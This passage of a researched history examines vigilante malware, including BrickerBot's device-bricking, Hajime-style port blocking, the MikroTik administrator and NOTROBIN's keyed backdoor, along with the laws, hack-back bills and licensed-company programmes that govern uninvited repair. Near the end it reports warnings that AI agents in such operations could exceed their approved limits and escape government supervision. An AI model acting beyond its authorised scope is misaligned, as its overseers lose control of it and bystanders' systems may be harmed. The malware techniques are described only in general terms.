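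Mirai's descendants are still active. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026) cites a count of more than 21,000 botnet command servers worldwide, up 24% in the second half of 2025, with the Mirai family at the centre of the increase. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026), Mirai's method still works largely unchanged on routers, video recorders and cameras, and there are now more devices to attack. Wifatch and Hajime may have kept some devices out of criminal botnets for a few hours or days at a time, but they left the vulnerable firmware in place.

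## BrickerBot and later vigilantes, 2016–2020

Hajime and Wifatch protected devices whose firmware they could not repair. BrickerBot, a contemporary of Hajime, disabled such devices instead. Its anonymous author, who called himself the Janitor ("Janit0r"), said he had disabled more than 10 million devices between November 2016 and December 2017. Later vigilantes mostly went back to blocking the security hole, and at least one kept a backdoor into the devices.

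### How BrickerBot disabled a device

On 20 March 2017 an unknown program began logging in to Radware's honeypots and trying to destroy them. Radware's *"BrickerBot" Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service* (2017) explains that it entered over Telnet by guessing factory passwords, starting with the one for Dahua cameras that Mirai also used. It then overwrote the device's storage with random data, removed its route to the internet, deleted its files and restarted it, by which time the device might have no usable software left to start. According to Silicon UK, even a factory reset could not revive some devices.

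BrickerBot did not copy itself to its victims, so it was not a worm. Pascal Geenens, the Radware researcher who discovered it, explained in Radware's *Virtual Case Notes* (2017) that the malware ran on a few hacked devices and attacked others from there. Most of these devices were wireless network equipment made by Ubiquiti and running an old remote-login program.

The Janitor later confirmed this in his farewell essay, *Internet Chemotherapy* (2017), though he put the number of hacked routers he controlled in the hundreds of thousands. He was therefore running a botnet of his own. Neither the owners of those routers nor the owners of the devices he destroyed had agreed to take part.

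A second version appeared within an hour of the first and hid its origin behind Tor, a network that relays traffic to make it anonymous. It overwrote more kinds of storage and made 333 attempts on the honeypot, while the first made 1,895 in about five days. In April a third version made 1,293 attempts in under 12 hours, at least five times as many per hour as the first. A fourth version attacked from a single machine, which repeated the same attack 90 times.

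All of these figures are counts of visits to Radware's decoys. They give a fair idea of how active BrickerBot was from week to week, but they can't be used to work out how many devices it destroyed.

### The Janitor's argument

The Janitor thought the internet was "seriously ill" by late 2016. Milder remedies had failed, and he expected botnets of millions of devices. He compared his project to chemotherapy, which does harm and would not be given to a healthy patient.

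He also maintained that bricking was "plan B", for devices so badly designed that he saw no way to protect them. He had been cleaning up providers' networks without damage since 2015, and he told the news site Bleeping Computer that BrickerBot first tried to secure each device. Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices* mentions 84 routines written for this purpose. He wrote that he decided to sabotage other people's equipment after someone published the router flaw that Mirai used in November 2016.

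His reasoning is hard to dismiss for a device like that. If someone cleans it and leaves it online, the next worm can take it over within minutes, whereas a bricked device can't attack anyone. The owner would not act because the device still worked, and the manufacturer had little reason to because it had already been paid.

The Janitor was most persuasive about the remaining group, the internet providers. Many let anyone on the internet reach the control ports of their customers' modems, though a simple filter would have stopped it. He wrote that he had sabotaged some large providers' equipment for months and they still had not managed to close the hole. He asked how they would ever notice Mirai, which left the modems working, if they could not deal with an attack that visibly cut off their customers.

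He called his work a "temporary band-aid" that gave other people time to press their providers, demand security updates from manufacturers and lobby for laws.

A defender could add that bricking moves the burden of a bad device from strangers back to its owner, as Schneier's externality argument seems to call for. Quarantine does this too, and it worked well in the trial by Çetin and colleagues. The provider can restore a customer's connection afterwards and doesn't need to destroy anything.

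Bricking a device may not remove the danger for long. Shattuck, a researcher at the security company F5, pointed out that the owner may replace it with one that is just as insecure.

### What the released code confirms

When he retired on 10 December 2017, the Janitor published part of BrickerBot's code in a deliberately unreadable form. LevelBlue's *BrickerBot mod_plaintext Analysis* concentrated on the attacks it contained, and a programmer writing as nyoshimizu worked out the structure of the whole program by hand.

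The code matches the attacks Radware recorded, most closely those of the third version. It recognises dozens of makes of device and has a set of destructive commands for each. Most of it consists of factory passwords and the commands to use after a successful login. The Janitor had boasted to readers of his "0-days", flaws nobody else knew about, but LevelBlue found only one, and it worked only for an attacker who had already logged in.

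The code also set a trap by making the machine running BrickerBot pose as a router. It accepted Telnet connections, rejected every password, and added each connecting machine to a list of targets. CRClean had used the same idea in 2001. Machines caught this way were very probably infected, because they had tried to log in to a stranger's router. But BrickerBot also read lists of targets from a separate scanning program, and the Janitor described campaigns against whole regions of the internet.

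There is much less support for the claim that BrickerBot tried to repair devices before bricking them. In LevelBlue's description of the attacks through web pages, BrickerBot first tried to brick the device. If it couldn't, it restored the factory settings, shut the device down or changed a setting to force it offline. Some commands replaced the password with a random one, which locked out both intruders and the owner. The 84 routines for securing devices may have been in the parts of the code that BrickerBot's creator did not publish, which included a program for spreading through providers' networks that he considered too dangerous to release.

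The fallback could also do harm by resetting a device to its factory settings, which restores the factory password. Allison Nixon, director of research at the security company Flashpoint, raised a related problem in an interview with Krebs (2018). Mirai often shut down a device's Telnet service after infecting it, and many infected devices were set to receive commands from servers that no longer existed. These devices were harmless and closed to other intruders until something restarted them, as BrickerBot often did.

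### Two million devices, then ten million

The Janitor said he had disabled 200,000 devices by January 2017, two million by late April and ten million by December. Geenens thought two million was probably too high, but said most owners would blame the device for failing and never suspect an attack.

LevelBlue considered the figure of ten million devices an exaggeration. BrickerBot only reset or switched off many of its targets, so their owners could restore them and BrickerBot could then attack them again. Ten million successful attacks would therefore mean fewer than ten million devices.

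Nixon was even more sceptical. None of the honeypot operators she had asked had ever seen BrickerBot. A reader replied under the interview that BrickerBot attacked only machines that had attacked one of its sensors, so a passive honeypot would miss it. The trap in the released code partly supports this. But Radware's honeypots were also passive, and they received thousands of attempts, so both Nixon's contacts and the reader must have had incomplete information.

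BrickerBot renamed some devices to warn their owners, which let outsiders count those devices. In late 2017 LevelBlue's analyst searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found about 30,000 with names indicating they had been hacked. Nyoshimizu found 43,680 in July 2018 and 21,091 three weeks later. None of the names exactly matched the released code, so another vigilante may have been responsible. The counts also leave out every device that BrickerBot destroyed, because Shodan lists only devices that are still online.

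In September 2017 the Janitor said he had disabled more than a million video recorders and cameras in three weeks. Nobody seems to have published an independent count, but a later case suggests that outsiders could have measured a bricking campaign on this scale. Between 25 and 27 October 2023 someone disabled about 600,000 routers belonging to one American internet provider. Researchers at the telecoms company Lumen saw the affected models disappear from the provider's network, according to CircleID's *Mystery Malware Takes Down 600000 Windstream Routers in Coordinated Attack* (2024).

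His figure also weakens his own argument. Ten million is more than sixteen times the 600,000 devices Mirai held at its peak. Devices came and went, so Mirai and its rivals must have infected many more than 600,000 over the year. Even so, if he really disabled ten million, a large share of them had probably not been attacking anyone.

### Customers without internet

Sierra Tel, a small provider in the Californian towns of Oakhurst and Mariposa, had the best-documented outage. Its customers began losing their connections around 10 April 2017. Sierra News Online's *Internet Issues For Some Sierra Tel Customers* described offices packed the next day with people waiting to exchange their modems.

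The company used up its 1,500 spare modems and tried to order 2,000 more, but the manufacturer could offer only 100 for the following week, according to Sierra News Online's *No Personal Data Compromised In Sierra Tel Hack*. SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider* reported that repairs took nearly two weeks.

Someone had reset the modems to factory settings, which left them unable to identify themselves to the network, but staff could reinstall the software and return them. The reset fits the fallback in BrickerBot's code, which lists a family of modems from the same manufacturer, Zyxel, among its targets.

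The Janitor's account of the outage changed. According to Slashdot's *US ISP Goes Down As Two Malware Families Go To War*, he first said that BrickerBot had been active on the network but that other malware had just infected the modems and might have caused some of the trouble. By December he was calling the outage one of his many "takedowns". He was probably involved, but how much of the damage he caused is uncertain.

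In July 2017 a similar attack hit two state-owned providers in India, BSNL and MTNL. Estimates of its size vary enormously:

- BSNL's chairman spoke of nearly 2,000 modems, in Millennium Post's *BSNL asks Net users to change password after malware attack* (2017), and a company statement in the Deccan Herald of a few thousand subscribers nationwide.
- The company's manager in the state of Karnataka counted at least 60,000 modems there alone, in a news report that the forum user brambedkar59 reposted as *Malware affects 60,000 BSNL broadband modems in Karnataka*.
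- Officials in Hyderabad believed that about 45% of broadband connections had trouble, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malware attacks BSNL broadband services nationwide*.
- MTNL's head told reporters that about 10,000 customers in Delhi were affected, The Quint reported.
- The Janitor claimed "a few hundred thousand" modems across both companies.

The Karnataka figure deserves more weight than the chairman's, because it came from the office that had to repair the modems and because a company has reason to play down an outage. Neither provider named a culprit. The Janitor wrote that he took public credit so that nobody would blame China, whose relations with India were tense at the time.

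In *Was It "BrickerBot"?*, Bose recorded symptoms that point to more than one intruder. Some modems sent their users to advertising or pornographic sites, which earns money for criminals but serves no purpose for a program trying to disable the modem. Quite a few modems that technicians had cleaned were attacked again as soon as they went back online.

These cases also contain the best evidence in the Janitor's favour. Sierra Tel closed the hole while it repaired the modems. Bose learned from customers' forum posts that BSNL had blocked Telnet and other remote logins across the country. Both companies could have done this earlier without an outage, but it took one to make them act. The outages cut off customers, few of whom could have known that their modems were insecure.

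### Rogers, Optify and Keycom

The Janitor said his first big target was Rogers, a large Canadian provider. By his account, the company that supplied Rogers's modems released firmware in January 2017 with a maintenance entrance that required no password. He said Mirai's operators found it, and he then bricked a large number of the modems. That month, Rogers asked its shops to return their stock of one new modem model for further testing. This request is consistent with faulty firmware, but it doesn't show that anyone bricked the modems, or how many.

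After retiring, he published two more essays, one about Rogers and one about the British providers Optify and Keycom. Readers on the forum that hosts a copy of *Internet Chemotherapy* summarised their contents. The Rogers essay included leaked configuration files and a few thousand hashes, presumably scrambled passwords that an attacker could try to recover. In the other, he claimed to have spent almost a year in control of a network used by British army staff, and published the names and keys of its wireless access points.

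If this is true, it damages his case more than the outages do. Keeping a network out of a botnet doesn't require staying inside the network for a year, and publishing its keys lets strangers in. He also said he had collected 95 gigabytes of logs and providers' configurations, which a person whose modem he had "secured" would not have known.

He claimed several other events, with varying degrees of support:

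| Event | The Janitor's claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom outage, November 2016 | He cut routers off from the internet to protect them | SANS Internet Storm Center cited tests in which an affected model resisted the attack but froze under moderate traffic |
| Video recorders in Washington, DC, January 2017 | Bricked recorders, which officials mistook for ransomware victims | A Romanian woman later pleaded guilty to a ransomware attack on the police camera system |
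| Movilnet, a Venezuelan mobile network, August 2017 | His clean-up cut off a few million users | The outage made the news, but the link to BrickerBot rests on his word |
| Hikvision and Dahua cameras and recorders, September 2017 | He disabled more than a million | The released code attacks both makes; no independent count |

BrickerBot posed a real danger to critical equipment. Geenens asked what would happen if it reached medical devices or those of the emergency services. The Janitor admitted that passwords he had found while attacking cameras "strongly implied airports and other important facilities". His list of Telnet targets also included printers, company firewalls and equipment for managing servers remotely. He wrote that he needed better ways to recognise risky targets, but by then the attacks had been going on for months.

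### Whether attacks declined

The Janitor cited figures from companies that defend websites against denial-of-service attacks, some of which look impressive. The largest attack Akamai recorded fell from 517 gigabits per second at the end of 2016 to 120 in the first quarter of 2017, and in the second quarter it saw none above 100. Verisign reported 55% fewer attacks in the second quarter than in the first.

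Some of his other claims don't stand up well. He cited an 89% drop in Akamai's large attacks between early 2016 and early 2017 as "concrete justification" for his work against Mirai, but Mirai did not exist until August 2016. He also wrote that Akamai's total for the second quarter of 2017 had fallen by 28%, but Akamai had reported a 28% rise. Cloudflare noticed a dramatic reduction in simple attacks later in 2017 and thought a change in its own policies might be partly responsible.

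F5 had noticed a lull in attacks on IoT devices and guessed that BrickerBot or Hajime might be the reason. The Janitor mocked the company for failing to make the obvious connection. Shattuck replied that without data on which devices had been disabled, a responsible researcher could only speculate.

These figures are all counts of attacks, which depend on what criminals choose to do as well as on how many devices they control. The infection counts by Antonakakis and colleagues come closer to measuring the number of devices, and they show Mirai shrinking sharply over the winter of 2016–17. If the Janitor really had disabled 200,000 devices by January, he could have contributed substantially to that decline. But Hajime was also spreading, and Deutsche Telekom and others were repairing their routers. The Janitor greatly expanded his operation only in March, after most of the decline.

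A better test of whether BrickerBot suppressed Mirai would compare infections by region, because BrickerBot attacked one region at a time, Asia and the Pacific in late July 2017 and Latin America from 9 August. If it suppressed Mirai, infections should have dropped first in Asia and the Pacific and then in Latin America. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, so no measured fall in Mirai infections can yet be credited to BrickerBot.

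Any effect was short-lived. A new strain of Mirai called Satori spread quickly in the last weeks of 2017, before the Janitor retired.

### Silex and the 2023 router attack

According to the reporter Waterman, Geenens predicted in April 2017 that BrickerBot would have imitators. Silex appeared in June 2019 and also wiped the firmware of IoT devices. It had bricked around 350 devices when a journalist began investigating, and 2,000 an hour later, according to *New Silex malware is bricking IoT devices, has scary plans* (2019). Its author promised that worse would follow. News reports described him as a 14-year-old who had started the project as a joke.

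Silex and BrickerBot would have looked the same to an owner. Even Geenens, who had the full sequence of commands that no camera owner would have had, had trouble working out a motive from the attacks alone. He told Ars Technica that he first thought BrickerBot was either a drastic attempt to stop botnets or the work of a criminal destroying a competitor's machines. SiliconANGLE's *Nasty new bot bricks devices in 'permanent denial-of-service' attack* (2017) reported that after seeing the second version, he wondered whether the attacker was angry or a troll.

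The 2023 attack on 600,000 routers remains unexplained. In IT Brew's *Lumen reports rare tailor-made router compromise and the security you can control* (2024), a Lumen engineer said such attacks are rare because the attacker gains nothing. Some people assumed the attack was a public service and applauded it. On NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, one member objected that nobody had shown these routers to be part of a botnet. Even if half of them were, he wrote, 300,000 people and businesses had lost their connection through no fault of their own. The same objection applies to BrickerBot, although its author explained his reasons.

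### The MikroTik administrator

In 2018 a Russian-speaking system administrator calling himself Alexey took a much gentler approach. Criminals were using a flaw in MikroTik routers, often to add cryptocurrency-mining code to the web pages people visited through them. MikroTik had released a fix in April, but many owners had not installed it. Alexey told the news site ZDNet that he had accessed and protected more than 100,000 of these routers.

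He added firewall rules that blocked access to the router from outside the owner's local network. In a comment beside the rules, he explained the flaw and gave the address of a Telegram channel where owners could ask questions.

This design avoided several faults of the earlier projects. The rules were saved in the router's settings, so they survived a restart, unlike Hajime's port blocks. He said he left no program behind, and an owner who objected could delete the rules. However, the firmware still had the flaw, and someone inside the local network could exploit it. The rules could also lock out an administrator who managed the router remotely.

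About 50 owners contacted him, or one for every 2,000 routers. A few thanked him, but most were outraged. Their replies are weak evidence of what the other owners would have thought. People who read their firewall rules are unusually attentive, and may have been annoyed partly because they could have made the change themselves. The owners who most needed help probably never learned that he had helped them.

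The angry owners still had a point. They knew that a stranger had gained full control of their routers, and they had only his word that he had changed nothing else.

### NOTROBIN

NOTROBIN shows why his word might not be enough. On 17 December 2019 the software company Citrix disclosed a serious flaw in its NetScaler appliances, which many organisations use to manage web traffic and let employees log in from home. Citrix did not release the first patches until 19 January 2020, and by then criminals had begun breaking in, often to install cryptocurrency miners.

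The security company FireEye found that one intruder was removing other intruders' malware. This intruder exploited the flaw through Tor and installed a program that FireEye named NOTROBIN. The program removed miners that it recognised and then stayed on the appliance to block new attacks. Attackers using this flaw had to place a file in a particular folder before they could run any commands, so NOTROBIN kept checking the folder and deleting such files. On one appliance it blocked more than a dozen attempts in about three days.

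But NOTROBIN did not delete files that contained a secret key. Anyone who knew the key could still use the original flaw to take over the appliance, while everyone else was blocked. FireEye found nearly 100 different keys in the copies it examined, so a single key would not have worked on every appliance. FireEye suspected that the intruder was collecting access for a later campaign.

That suspicion is reasonable but unproven. A well-meaning intruder might want to return to remove NOTROBIN once Citrix had released its patch. Wifatch and Hajime also kept a way in that was protected by a secret key, and neither is known to have attacked anyone. However, the White Team published most of Wifatch's code and admitted that it had back doors, while NOTROBIN's owner did not tell victims about theirs.

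### Telling repair from occupation

Like the original Mirai, the variant that appeared in November 2016 closed infected devices to later intruders by shutting down Telnet and blocking port 7547, SecurityWeek reported. Nixon told KrebsOnSecurity (2016) that she suspected its operator of renting out portions of the botnet to other criminals. A secured device is worth more to such a business because no competitor can take it from the paying customer.

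An owner therefore can't tell whether an intruder means well from the fact that it blocked a port. A friendly message is no better evidence, since a criminal can write one too, and an intruder who has behaved well so far may not continue to do so.

The most useful evidence would be proof that the intruder had left no way back in, but very few owners could obtain it. They would have to compare everything on the device with a clean copy of the manufacturer's software, and many cameras and routers offer no way to do this. Even FireEye's investigators had to analyse NOTROBIN's code to find the exception for files with the key. Anyone who tested the appliance from outside with an ordinary attack would have thought it was properly protected.

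A careful owner has to respond to a vigilante as to any other intruder, by reinstalling the software, changing the passwords and checking what else on the network the device could reach. For a company, this can cost far more than installing the patch would have. The vigilante saves work only for owners who never notice the intrusion or who decide to trust the vigilante. Intruders who occupy devices for their own use depend on the same two groups.

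## The legal status of uninvited repair

Most countries' criminal law treats a vigilante who repairs a device as an intruder, because guilt depends on whether the person had permission to access it. A good motive mainly affects sentencing and the prosecutor's decision whether to bring a case.

### Permission

The main US law against breaking into computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), whose text appears in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It covers practically any computer on the internet, including one abroad if its use affects American commerce. Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies if either the accused or the computer was in the country. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that about 80 countries have joined, requires its members to make certain acts crimes in their own law, including accessing a computer "without right" (Article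 2), damaging or altering data (Article 4) and seriously hindering a system (Article 5).

Section 17(8) of Britain's Computer Misuse Act has the clearest definition of permission. An act is unauthorised unless the person doing it is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether it may be done, or has consent from someone who is. It makes no difference whether the act benefits the computer.

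Leaving a factory password on a device does not amount to consent either. The White Team's defence, that anybody could have entered the same devices, shows only that the owners were careless. American courts dealt with a similar argument early on, in the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a worm in 1988. It guessed passwords and exploited software flaws, and it overloaded much of the early internet. Morris said he had meant no harm. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not that he intended the damage.

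### Patching a stranger's computer

Congress has since divided the CFAA's damage offence into three:

- knowingly sending a program or command and intentionally causing damage without authorisation;
- intentionally entering a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage;
- intentionally entering a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss, whatever the intruder expected to happen.

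"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. For the first offence, the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knowingly sent the code and intentionally impaired the machine.

A patcher has a plausible argument here, because a working patch leaves the system in better condition than before. If that argument succeeded, prosecutors might have to fall back on the lesser offence of entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, which carries up to a year in prison for a first offence. Welchia's actions would probably fit this offence, since it checked which edition of Windows a machine had and whether the July patch was missing.

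The argument is much weaker if something goes wrong. Welchia restarted machines without warning and crashed some websites. Its author may not have intended this, but the third damage offence does not require intent to cause damage. "Loss" includes the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring the system, so a company that spends weeks checking what a helpful worm did has suffered a loss even if the worm did no other harm.

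In Britain, knowingly entering a computer without permission is already an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Section 3 carries a maximum of ten years. It applies when someone knowingly does something unauthorised to a computer, and either intends to impair the computer or is reckless about whether they will. Hindering access to a program or data, even temporarily, also counts.

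Recklessness in English law means being aware of a risk and taking it unreasonably. Anyone able to write a patching worm knows that patches sometimes break other programs, and that nobody will be at the machine to fix them. Code Green's author had plainly considered this risk, because he warned that he would take no responsibility for damage.

The Budapest Convention comes closest to covering even a flawless patch, because Article 4 lists "alteration" of data alongside damage. But the convention lets each country limit that offence to cases of serious harm.

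### Occupying a router to guard it

Intention is easier to prove when a worm stays on the device. Section 3 covers a person who intends to "prevent or hinder access to any program or data", and this description fits Hajime's author well because he designed the worm to block ports. He also had it delete the rules that admitted the provider's management servers, and he must have known that this would hinder the provider's access. That would weaken a defence that he meant to hinder only criminals.

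It would not help him in Britain to say that he had never heard of any particular router, because the intention need not relate to a particular computer. The law there also treats a series of acts in the same way as a single act. In the United States, intentional damage carries up to a year in prison in minor cases, but up to ten years if it causes $5,000 of loss or affects ten or more computers within a year. A worm like Hajime would reach ten computers almost immediately.

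Restarting a device removed the early versions of Hajime, but that would be no defence under section 3. The CFAA's definition of damage also does not require the damage to last.

### Destroying a camera

BrickerBot's author, the Janitor, intended to disable the devices and said so in public. If prosecuted, he could dispute little except his identity and his excuse. Under the CFAA, the maximum sentence rises from 10 years to 20 if the offender recklessly causes serious injury, and to life if he recklessly causes a death.

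Britain has a further offence, section 3ZA, for unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the economy, the environment or national security. Damage to welfare includes disrupting a communications system or health services. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act risks serious harm to people's lives or health, or to national security. The prosecution must show that the person intended such damage or was reckless about it. The Janitor's admission that some of his passwords seemed to belong to airports would count against him.

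| Act | What is hardest to prove | Maximum in the US, first offence | Maximum in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a computer | That the patch impaired anything | 1 year for access alone; 5 for reckless damage to ten or more computers | 2 years for access alone; 10 under section 3 |
| Guarding a router | That blocking a port was meant to impair it | 10 years | 10 years |
| Destroying a camera | Who did it | 10 years; 20 or life if people are hurt or killed | 10 years; 14 or life under section 3ZA |

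Publishing the code can be a separate crime in Britain. Section 3A covers anyone who supplies a program believing it is likely to be used for one of these offences.

### Suing the repairer

The CFAA also lets victims sue, but the rules suit companies better than households. A claim based on cost alone needs at least $5,000 of loss within a year. A provider such as Sierra Tel would have met that threshold easily, but the owner of one ruined camera could hardly do so alone. Claimants must also sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The same provision rules out claims for negligently designed hardware, software or firmware, so a camera's owner can't use this law against the manufacturer that chose the password. The vigilante who exploited the password could be liable but in practice is anonymous, so the owner usually recovers nothing from either.

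### Necessity, implied consent and defence of others

According to the official commentary on the Budapest Convention, consent, self-defence or necessity can make an otherwise criminal act lawful, and each country decides the details. Someone who releases a program that enters devices in a hundred countries could therefore need a valid defence in each of them.

Necessity is the natural legal defence for the Janitor, who compared his work to chemotherapy. American courts have generally required an imminent harm, no reasonable lawful alternative, a direct link between the act and avoiding the harm, and a choice of the lesser evil. In 2001 the Supreme Court doubted whether federal courts may apply the defence when the statute does not provide for it. English courts have mostly confined the defence to threats of death or serious injury, which an attack on a website seldom involves.

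The Janitor would struggle on nearly every point. Many of his targets had probably never attacked anyone, so no harm from them was imminent. He could have reported them to internet providers, though he would answer that providers had ignored worse problems. He also could not show that bricking devices had reduced Mirai infections. The defence fits better where a program acts only against a machine that has just attacked it, as CRClean was designed to do. Even then, the defendant would have to explain why blocking the traffic was not enough.

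Implied consent assumes that owners would have agreed if anyone had been able to ask them. English law accepts this reasoning for physical property. Under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person has a lawful excuse if he honestly believed that the owner would have consented to the damage had the owner known the circumstances. The Computer Misuse Act has no equivalent provision. A sincere belief that the owners had actually agreed could still defeat the charge, because the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew he had no permission. The White Team would find it hard to claim that belief, because it conceded that ethical software should ask first.

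The US Navy's decision to test Microsoft's patch first and the angry replies to the MikroTik administrator suggest that many owners would not have agreed to a repair anyway. Even owners who might welcome one would not necessarily agree to let their router search for the next victim.

The law on defending others allows reasonable force against an attacker, but the owner of an infected camera is a second victim, who has usually done nothing worse than leave a password unchanged. Comparisons with stopping a burglar are therefore misleading, because destroying the camera does nothing to the person directing it. Dave Dittrich, a security researcher quoted by eWeek, objected more broadly to such comparisons, which he thought "extremely difficult to get right" unless both sides had a deep technical understanding.

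### Who has been charged

Nobody appears to have been publicly charged over Welchia, Hajime or BrickerBot. Their authors are still anonymous, so the lack of charges is weak evidence of how a court would treat them. Computer crimes also usually go unpunished. According to a 2019 House bill, the US Justice Department prosecuted 165 computer fraud cases in 2017. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so it is probably too late to charge Welchia's author or the Janitor in the United States, unless a sealed indictment exists. England has no such limit for serious offences.

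Courts have punished people who did similar things. Jeffrey Lee Parson, a teenager who released a variant of Blaster, was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2005. Max Butler, a Californian security consultant, acted more like the vigilantes. In 1998 he broke into US military and other government computers through a flaw in BIND, the program that Lion later exploited, and then patched it. He also left himself a back door, which makes his case more like NOTROBIN than like the MikroTik administrator's. He pleaded guilty, and in 2001 a judge sentenced him to 18 months as well.

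A charging policy that the Justice Department adopted in May 2022 might give an American patcher some help. Under it, federal prosecutors should decline cases against good-faith security research, which includes correcting a flaw. But the work must be designed to avoid harm to people, and the policy gives defendants no rights they could enforce in court. It also does not bind state prosecutors or prevent lawsuits. It might cover a researcher who carefully fixed one device, but a self-spreading program would be much harder to describe as designed to avoid harm.

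Britain has been slower to protect researchers. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for people who find and report flaws. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* still contained no such defence in August 2026. A defence for finding and reporting flaws would not cover changing the settings on a stranger's device.

### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

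In October 2017, members of Congress Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the US House of Representatives' *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017), which would have legalised some private counter-hacking. It died in committee. In June 2019, Graves and 15 colleagues introduced a new version, the US House of Representatives' *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019), but it also died.

The 2019 bill would have given victims of a "persistent unauthorized intrusion" a defence against criminal charges for entering the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt continuing activity against their own network, or watch the attacker's methods. Victims would first have had to notify the FBI and wait for its acknowledgement, but not for its approval. The defence would have expired after two years, and American targets of these counter-intrusions could still have sued.

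The Register's *US Congress mulls first 'hack back' revenge law* (2017) reported that the bill would let victims destroy data stolen from them. The 2019 text excludes anyone who intentionally destroys or makes unusable any information on another person's computer, unless the information belongs to the victim. It also excludes intentional remote access to an "intermediary" computer, which an attacker has used to launch or disguise an attack but does not own or mainly control.

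None of the vigilantes in this history would have qualified, because they were not victims defending their own networks. BrickerBot also destroyed information that the bill protected. Even Brian Krebs, whose website Mirai flooded, would have had trouble qualifying, because a flood of traffic from outside isn't obviously an intrusion into his computer. If he had qualified, the infected cameras would probably have counted as intermediaries. A lawyer could argue that Mirai's operator was in "primary control" of them, but deleting the malware would still have destroyed information that did not belong to Krebs.

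Supporters of the bill argued that the police could not keep up and that defenders did not know what the law allowed. Sinema cited the breach at the credit agency Equifax. The Cipher Brief more recently argued for a narrower right, noting that in forty years Congress has never settled whether a victim may interrupt a data theft in progress. It is reasonable to want this settled, and a law could do so without letting anyone into a third party's machine.

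One objection to the bill is that a victim can easily misidentify the attacker and harm people who never consented. The bill's findings warned of escalation and of harm to intermediary computers, and urged defenders to use extreme caution to avoid breaking other countries' laws. Congress could have removed liability under the CFAA, but a company that entered a computer in Germany would still have been subject to German law.

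### Licensed companies, 2025–2026

Later proposals rely on government licences. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill to revive letters of marque for use against cybercriminals. These commissions once let private shipowners attack enemy vessels. The bill was still in committee a year later, according to Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official writing for Aspen Digital.

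In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the Trump administration promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks, but Lawfare noted that the strategy did not authorise companies to act. A presidential memorandum of 12 August, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), gave that authorisation. It creates a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on, disrupt or destroy the systems of foreign criminal groups. Two directors, one each from the Justice Department and Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing, and they may not approve one likely to kill or seriously injure people. A company may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. If it finds that it has hit an American's computer by mistake, it must stop and report this.

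The programme relies on an exemption in the CFAA for the lawfully authorised activity of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, point out that no court has decided whether the exemption protects a private company working for such an agency. They think the operations could include taking down botnets and removing malware, so federal law might one day let a company do to a Brazilian camera what Hajime did. The memorandum does not help volunteers acting alone, and it does not address what happens if Brazil objects or an American state prosecutes.

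Lynch considers the programme a way round Congress, which has the constitutional power to grant letters of marque. He also doubts that signing an approval amounts to control, because the company itself must notice when an operation has gone wrong. That concern grows if the company uses AI agents. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warns that AI agents make an operation more likely to exceed its approved limits. Cooper and Chertoff add that an agent that exceeded those limits would by definition be acting outside government supervision, and so perhaps outside the exemption.

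Nikita Shah and Emily Harding make a qualified case for the programme in CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*. They argue that companies have skills and speed that an overstretched government needs, and suggest starting with a pilot, such as one to seize criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. They also want Congress to give participants blanket legal protection at first and review it after a year. That would reassure companies but remove much of the pressure on them to avoid harming bystanders, unless the victims could claim compensation from the government instead.

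For now, companies have reason to hesitate. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) expects that executives at firms large enough to make a difference will be unwilling to accept such poorly defined legal risks. In *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that in mid-October the government was still preparing to appoint the programme's leaders and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies.

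## Clean-up by police, courts and network operators, 2008–2026

### Kraken, a botnet that researchers could have removed

In 2008 Cody Pierce and Pedram Amini, researchers at the network security company TippingPoint, found that they could remove malicious software from other people's computers almost as easily as the vigilantes did, but their employer decided against it. They were studying Kraken, a botnet of about 400,000 computers that sent spam. Each infected computer searched for its command server by trying a series of internet addresses that Kraken generated by a formula. Pierce and Amini worked out the formula and registered some of the addresses. Infected computers then connected to TippingPoint's server, making more than 1.8 million requests in seven days, eWeek reported.

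The researchers had also decoded Kraken's commands and could have sent each computer an "update" that removed the program. Pierce said this would have taken one more click. In *Kraken Infiltration Revives "Friendly Worm" Debate*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, Anonymous Stallion pointed out that, unlike a counter-worm, the remedy would come from a server that its owners could turn off. It would also have reached only infected computers, because only they connected to the server.

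David Endler, TippingPoint's director of security research, opposed the idea because nobody could know what an infected computer was doing. It might be keeping a patient alive, and TippingPoint might be liable if the computer failed. Pierce told eWeek that doing nothing was like watching a mugging and walking away. Andrew Hay of Q1 Labs, another security company, opposed sending any command to a machine without its user's knowledge and approval, even for the good of the internet.

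Leaving the machines alone was also risky, because Kraken's operator could send them a faulty update at any time. But TippingPoint could not test its command on 400,000 unknown computers, and it had no authority to take that risk for their owners. Unlike antivirus programs, which have also crashed computers, the command would run on machines where nobody had chosen to install it.

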